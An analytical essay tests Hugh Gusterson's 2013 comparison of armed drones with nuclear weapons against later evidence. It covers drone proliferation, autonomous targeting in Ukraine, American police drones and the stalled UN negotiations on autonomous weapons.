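Bundy's other example supports Gusterson better. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should develop a hydrogen bomb. They all hoped its development could be avoided, and most of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi suggested that the United States invite other nations to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought this could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance, as the United States had just detected the Soviet one.

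Nobody put this idea to Truman. At the decisive meeting in January 1950, which lasted seven minutes, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. Everyone present nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice".

Bundy thought Truman had decided correctly on the evidence before him, but that his advisers had given him too crude a choice. He accepted the physicist Herbert York's technical argument that the United States would have had time to catch up even if it had waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but he did not think a president could have survived the political damage. He also did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban. In his 1982 essay, he drew a lesson about "why men did not even make the attempt".

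This lesson is more modest than Gusterson's and easier to defend. It requires a government to look seriously for a mutual agreement before building a new weapon, but it doesn't assume the agreement would succeed. Bundy also thought the timing was crucial, since a test ban could prevent hydrogen bombs only if it came before the first test.

That makes the hydrogen bomb a close parallel to the autonomous drone, which was also still a goal when Gusterson wrote. But the two differ on verification. A hydrogen bomb test is hard to hide, and the Fermi-Rabi proposal relied on that. A country could test target-selection software indoors and then load it onto a drone that looks the same as before.

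### What was the lead worth?

Gusterson is right that the American monopoly lasted four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had expected it to last longer. Stanford University Press' *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes the fear in America when Stalin proved them wrong. The advantage was also smaller than it looked. Correll notes that as late as 1947 the United States had no atomic bomb assembled and ready for use.

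It is harder to say whether the arms race left Americans less safe. Gusterson has a strong case about its cost, including the clean-up of production sites, which he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. To answer them, Gusterson has to show that both countries could have held back. Even Bundy accepted that hydrogen warheads could sometimes be useful in a moderate policy of deterrence.

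The American lead in drones did prove short. *Drone Wars* describes a report in which the campaign group Drone Wars UK counted nine more countries using armed drones within about five years. But in 2013 the United States had no monopoly to bargain with, because Britain and Israel already used armed drones.

Drones were also more useful to the United States from day to day than nuclear bombs had been. Bundy argued that nuclear superiority gave a country little political influence, because leaders on both sides feared any nuclear war. The United States was regularly using drones to kill people it considered dangerous, so limits would have meant giving up something its leaders valued. This makes agreement less likely than the nuclear comparison suggests.

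### Objections from Slashdot

The 2013 column does not seem to have drawn a published rebuttal either. Foreign Policy in Focus quoted it with approval and added that terrorists could obtain armed drones much more easily than nuclear weapons, without discussing how this affected the comparison. Slashdot readers were more critical. Under Lasrick's post, a user called mlts pointed out that nuclear weapons need rare materials that are very hard to refine, whereas anyone could buy a simple drone for $100. Another, Penguinisto, wrote that even a small nuclear weapon could do far more damage than 1,000 drones.

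The difference in destructive power matters because it affects how much a country should give up to avoid an arms race. Fermi and Rabi opposed the hydrogen bomb because its power had no limit, whereas the power of a Predator drone with two Hellfire missiles is plainly limited. The nuclear comparison therefore gives little support to anything as ambitious as the international authority proposed in 1946. It can still support narrower rules, because a country can regret setting a precedent even if the weapon does not threaten whole cities.

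Several readers made a different objection, that a drone is only a way to deliver a weapon. A piloted aircraft can fire the same missile, and a drone could carry a nuclear bomb. Rawnsley's *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s* describes a US Air Force project, begun in late 1949 and later abandoned, to turn B-47 bombers into remotely piloted carriers for nuclear weapons.

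The delivery-vehicle objection works against treating all drones as a single new kind of weapon. One Slashdot reader, NicBenjamin, made the common argument that a drone can spare civilians because it watches a house for longer than a jet could. Someone who claimed to fly F-16s replied that he had often spent 8 to 16 hours in the cockpit, some of it watching targets in Iraq. But a means of delivery can change how often a government uses force, and the objection is weakest against an autonomous drone, which does more than deliver the weapon.

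A low price mostly makes limits on a weapon harder to enforce. The reason for limits remains, and in one way Gusterson's case is stronger, because other countries can copy a cheap weapon sooner, which leaves the leading country less time to influence the rules. Governments cannot control drones by guarding a rare metal, so they would have to agree on conduct, such as where a state may carry out strikes or whether a person must approve each one. A strike on foreign soil usually leaves wreckage and witnesses, so outsiders could often detect a strike in a forbidden place, but it would be much harder to tell whether a person had approved it. Neither rule would stop a terrorist who builds a drone from shop-bought parts.

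### Richard Falk's gloomier comparison

Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, used the same history in Boston Review and came to a less hopeful conclusion. He regards the American offer of 1946 as one-sided, because the United States would have kept the materials and experience to win any race to rearm. When disarmament failed, the United States turned to a "plan B", the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, they would get help with nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Falk thinks the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

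Falk expects one of two futures for armed drones. Either they will spread without regulation, or a few powerful states will reserve the right to use them across borders while allowing everyone else only surveillance drones at home. He calls the second outcome the lesser evil. Gusterson presents American leaders as free to choose limits, but Falk thinks drones are probably too attractive, militarily and commercially, for leaders to do so.

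Falk also answers the point about destructive power. Fear of catastrophe has to some extent held back the use of nuclear weapons, but a cheap weapon that kills a few people at a time inspires no such fear, so drone strikes could become routine. One of the Slashdot readers, bob_super, had the same worry, and noted that after two atomic bombs had killed people, the world came to treat using another as an absolute last resort.

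In a 2014 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Emma Hansen saw more reason for optimism. She argued that the United States first used both atomic bombs and armed drones during crises, when the public was ready to accept almost anything that promised safety. No emergency in 2014 required autonomous weapons, so governments had an unusual chance to ban them before anyone used them. That chance would last only until a government believed, as Truman had in 1950, that a rival was about to develop a new weapon first.

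## How have his 2013 predictions about drones held up?

Gusterson's 2013 column made four predictions about what would follow if drone development continued "unchecked". The first, that armed drones would spread, has held up best. Engineers have built drones that can find their own targets, though there is little firm evidence of their use. American police fly drones over many cities but have generally not armed them. For more than a decade after the column appeared, no terrorist killed anyone in the United States with a drone.

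### More states and far more armed groups

Gusterson's first prediction was "proliferation", as with nuclear weapons. He wrote that only the United States, Britain and Israel had used armed drones, but that Russia and China were watching American operations carefully and many countries might want such a "relatively cheap technology". His list omitted Iran, which, according to his own later book, had armed drones in the 1980s.

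Later counts measure different things. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) counts the countries that operated armed drones, whether or not they had fired them. *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* and *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world* are about drone use. Both are articles from Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace, a research organisation. The figure in *What's driving conflict today?*, from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, covers only non-state armed groups.

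| Count | Date or period | States | Armed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusterson | up to November 2013 | 3 had used armed drones | – |
| Vision of Humanity | 2018 | 16 | 6 |
| Center for the Study of the Drone | 2020 | 12 confirmed as operating armed drones | – |
| Vision of Humanity | 2023 | 40 | 91 |
| ACLED | five years to 2025 | – | 469 |
| Vision of Humanity | 2018 to 2025 | – | 565 |

The 40 states in the 2023 row are presumably those that had used drones in attacks, because 95 countries already had military drones of some kind in 2020. Part of the jump from 91 groups to 469 may come from counting smaller groups, because ACLED includes militias and gangs. But ACLED found that 58 groups used drones in an attack for the first time in 2025, which suggests that much of the growth is real. According to Vision of Humanity, drone attacks rose by about 11,500 per cent between 2018 and 2025.

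Drone attacks have risen quickly in Colombia, where ACLED recorded one in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none in 2023 and 333 in 2025. In Africa, ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, and attributes more than half to the jihadist group JNIM and the separatist Azawad Liberation Front. The title of Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) suggests that some of these fighters learned from the war in Ukraine.

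The spread of drones is still uneven. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, report that more than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups took place in the Middle East and North Africa. Hundreds of groups have used an armed drone, but many may have done so only once or twice.

Gusterson also warned that if other countries used drones unlawfully against people they called terrorists, the United States would "hardly be in a position to condemn them". Turkey's strikes on Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria come closest to the practice he described. But when Russia began firing Iranian-designed drones at Ukrainian cities in 2022, the United States condemned the attacks and imposed sanctions on the suppliers. Its own record may have made the criticism less persuasive, but nobody can show that Russia or Turkey would have held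 back if the United States had.

### Drones that choose their targets

Gusterson's second prediction was that drones would become smarter and more threatening. He wrote that the "jackpot" for an engineer would be a drone that could identify and destroy targets without a human in the loop, and he asked whether the world would be better off once several countries had one.

At least one weapon of this kind existed when he wrote. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area, detects enemy radar and dives into the transmitter without anyone approving the particular target. But radar's distinctive signal is much easier for software to recognise than a soldier or a truck in a camera picture, and Ukraine and Russia have made most of their progress in image recognition.

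Much of what people call autonomy in that war covers only the last seconds of a flight. A pilot flies a small drone by watching video from its camera, but the connection often fails near the target because the enemy is jamming the radio signal or the drone has dropped behind a hill. The pilot therefore marks a vehicle on the screen before the picture disappears, and software tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it. A human has still chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon. Both armies also use a simpler remedy, a drone controlled through a hair-thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it, so there is no radio link to jam.

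Daily Maverick (2025) reports that Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spider's Web, using what it claimed were 117 smuggled drones. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI and detonated automatically on reaching the aircraft. That is more independence than steering through only the last few hundred metres, but Ukrainian planners had selected the airfields and the bombers months in advance.

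The evidence that drones choose their own targets is weaker. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone was choosing its own targets at the time, or that it had killed anyone. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses an onboard computer to search for and select targets. Ukraine had examined the hardware, but as Russia's enemy it is not a neutral source, and the hardware does not show how often Russia lets the computer select targets.

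Broader claims have appeared since then. The Institute for Economics & Peace's Global Peace Index for 2026 reports that autonomous systems in Ukraine engage targets without an operator in the loop, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That wording could include a drone that has lost contact after its pilot picked the target. Deen (2026) describes growing deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Campaigners for a ban, who would have reason to exaggerate, are more cautious. They told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in select cases but not widely, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

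The technology has arrived roughly as Gusterson predicted, but its regular use remains unproven. He was less accurate about why armies would want it. In *Drone*, he imagines tiny assassination drones that at first need a human to confirm each face. The CIA removes the human after a contractor, distracted by a video game, approves a strike too late. In Ukraine, the main reason has been jamming, which makes a drone useless if it has to wait for instructions. Slow human approval matters more in Gaza, where targeting software has reportedly cut human review to about 20 seconds per strike, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

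### Attacks on Americans at home

Gusterson's third prediction was "blowback". He thought it "probably only a matter of time before Americans are attacked on American soil" by terrorists with drones. They might fly bombs into skyscrapers, shopping malls or airliners, or carry chemical or biological weapons over sports games.

When Gusterson made his predictions in 2013, there had already been a plot of this kind, though no attack. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned to fly large model aircraft packed with explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged a man in Tennessee with planning to fly an explosive-laden drone into an electricity substation in Nashville. Undercover FBI employees had been in contact with both men before their arrests.

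A few people have gone further than planning. In 2020 a small drone trailing copper wire crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania without doing damage. American security agencies concluded that its operator had probably meant to cause a short circuit. In another Pennsylvania case, police investigating explosions in 2019 found homemade bombs and a drone at the home of a man they suspected of dropping explosives near his former girlfriend's house. The second case is closer to the armed drone attacks on spouses and neighbours that Gusterson imagined in *Drone* than to the terrorism in the column.

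Unexplained sightings are much more common and have often turned out to be harmless. In late 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 tips about mysterious drones reported in New Jersey. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings they had examined were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Neither these sightings nor the repeated drone flights over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in December 2023 were attacks, but the Langley flights were more serious because the military confirmed them and did not publicly identify who was responsible.

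In 2021, Frantzman's *How Drones Shaped Warfare — and Israel* described drones as an increasing threat to American troops in Iraq. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. But Gusterson's column was about civilians in their own country, so these deaths do not fulfil its prediction.

One reason may be that a gun or a truck is easier to obtain and can kill more people than one small drone. Investigators also have more chances to discover a plot that needs explosives and technical help. Operation Spider's Web shows that a capable attacker can hide drones near a target long before using them, but it took a national security service to do it.

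### Police drones

In his fourth prediction, Gusterson warned of "a police state on steroids". He expected police drones to record licence plates at protests, follow suspects and film people in their backyards. He also feared that police would eventually arm the drones, since US Customs and Border Protection had considered fitting its ten drones with "non-lethal weapons".

He was right that the police would adopt drones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had identified roughly 1,500 American police agencies with drones by 2024. Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and other departments have copied the practice. The Chula Vista drones often arrive before an officer, and police there say the video sometimes shows that no officer needs to come. However, the drones fly over the homes of uninvolved people on the way to each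 call.

The border agency has also flown its large drones over protests, as Gusterson feared. It sent one over Minneapolis in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd, and it flew others over Los Angeles during the immigration protests of June 2025. Courts have set some limits on aerial surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore programme that had used piloted aeroplanes rather than drones to record people's movements across most of the city during daylight.

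Police have not gone on to arm their drones. North Dakota came closest in 2015, when it banned lethal weapons on police drones but left room for devices such as tasers and tear gas. An earlier draft of the law had banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed the ban after lobbying on behalf of the police. Since 2018 federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, proposed putting them on drones to stop school shootings. Most of its ethics board resigned and the company paused the project.

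American police did kill a man with a remotely controlled machine in 2016, when officers in Dallas used a ground robot to carry a bomb to a gunman who had murdered five of their colleagues. This supports Gusterson's fear that police would borrow military methods. But it did not start a general move towards armed robots, and the "slippery slope" in the column has been less steep than he feared. When San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police robots use deadly force, public anger made them reverse the decision a week later.

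### The proposed ban

After these warnings, Gusterson mentioned an international ban on autonomous weapons as a remedy. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded in 2009 by academics who study robotics, ethics and weapons, had been urging one. The timing looked promising because, in the same month as the column, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva.

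Thirteen years later, the convention's members had not begun to negotiate a ban. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop an agreement. The UN General Assembly needs only a majority, but its resolutions are not binding. It passed a resolution calling for attention to autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, and a stronger one by 166 to 3 in 2024. Another resolution won the support of 163 states in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

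António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, which made that year's conference in Geneva an important test. In August the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross also asked for binding rules, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Then 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of a timetable.

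Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On Friday a draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol". Overnight this became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the Russian delegation reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

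The final agreement gives countries until 2028 to produce an instrument whose legal status is still unsettled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. The agreement doesn't commit any country to a ban, and Russia or the United States can still veto the resulting instrument.

American policy has never required a human in the loop. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, a year before the column, and revised it in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. A weapon can meet these requirements without a person approving each attack. In 2026 the United States still preferred to let each country impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny, and the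 Pentagon had set up its own working group on autonomous weapons.

### The case against a ban

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the American policy. In a 2018 interview with the Bulletin, quoted in Slashdot's *'Don't Fear the Robopocalypse'*, he argued that a competent programmer could build a crude autonomous weapon in a garage. A plan to keep the technology out of people's hands therefore seemed "really naive" to him, and he said countries should expect terrorists and rogue regimes to use it.

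This is a convincing objection to a ban that tries to control the technology, but a much weaker one to a ban on use. Many chemists could make a poison gas, yet most governments have given up chemical weapons, and the prohibition has kept gas attacks rare even though Syria broke it. Scharre himself considered it an open question whether states would use autonomous weapons on a large scale, and a treaty could influence that.

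He also pointed out that at least 30 countries already had automated defences that a human supervises and can stop. They had used these systems for decades without disaster, and he thought the systems might become more valuable against swarms of drones. A sweeping ban could outlaw these defences along with the drones that Gusterson feared. A narrower treaty could let a ship shoot down incoming missiles while forbidding weapons that search for and attack people. Scharre, too, wanted to keep humans involved in lethal decisions as far as feasible, though he admitted that he did not know what this would look like in practice.

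One Slashdot reader asked whether you would rather have a carefully tested robot come to your village or a squad of soldiers who had not slept for two days and had just seen a comrade lose a leg. The question is fair, because frightened people do make terrible mistakes, but it assumes that the robot can tell villagers from fighters, which is the hardest thing to test. Another reader replied that a robot would give everyone up the chain of command an excuse when the wrong person died.

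Jamming is the most practical reason to reject a ban. A country that kept its promise to have a human approve every strike could lose many of its drones to jamming by an enemy that had made no such promise. Ukraine would find that hard to accept while Russia was attacking it. Software that follows a target a pilot has already chosen reduces the problem, and a treaty could allow it, but it would not help a drone that must search for moving vehicles after losing contact with its pilot.

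Supporters could also leave the Geneva forum, as Løvold recommends. Gusterson suggested a similar route in *Drone* for banning targeted killing outside war zones. He expected little help from Washington and looked to the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, which campaigners and sympathetic states had achieved without US help. The landmine treaty has since become a less encouraging model, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it for fear of a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers might still make autonomous weapons less respectable, but its members would be tempted to leave when they feared an attack, which is when the treaty would matter.

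### What the column missed

Gusterson wrote in the column that drones could be cheap, both when explaining why other countries might copy the United States and when warning about terrorists. But he did not foresee armies using cheap drones by the million. The Predator, the drone he mostly wrote about, cost several million dollars and needed a satellite link. A small attack drone in Ukraine costs about $500, and the Ukrainian defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million of them in 2024.

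Most such drones never reach a target, but at that price this matters little. They have still changed who can fight with drones and against whom. In *Drone*, Gusterson describes the armed drone as an "inherently colonialist technology", dependent on communications that only the most advanced countries have and usable only against countries too weak to shoot it down. Ukraine and Russia both have air defences, yet each attacks the other with drones every day, and Colombian guerrillas can use drones without satellites. The earlier column, which emphasised how cheap drones are, predicted this better than the book did.

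The picture of the pilot who kills in complete safety also fits cheap drones less well. Many pilots in Ukraine work within a few miles of the front, and enemy drone crews search for them. The risk to pilots has not made drone warfare any less dangerous for civilians. Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026) reports that civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. In Sudan, drones caused nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that UN monitors documented in the first ten months of 2026.

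Neither of Gusterson's main remedies would have prevented most of this. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover a drone whose pilot picks the target, and his later proposal to confine armed drones to recognised war zones would allow them in Ukraine and Sudan.
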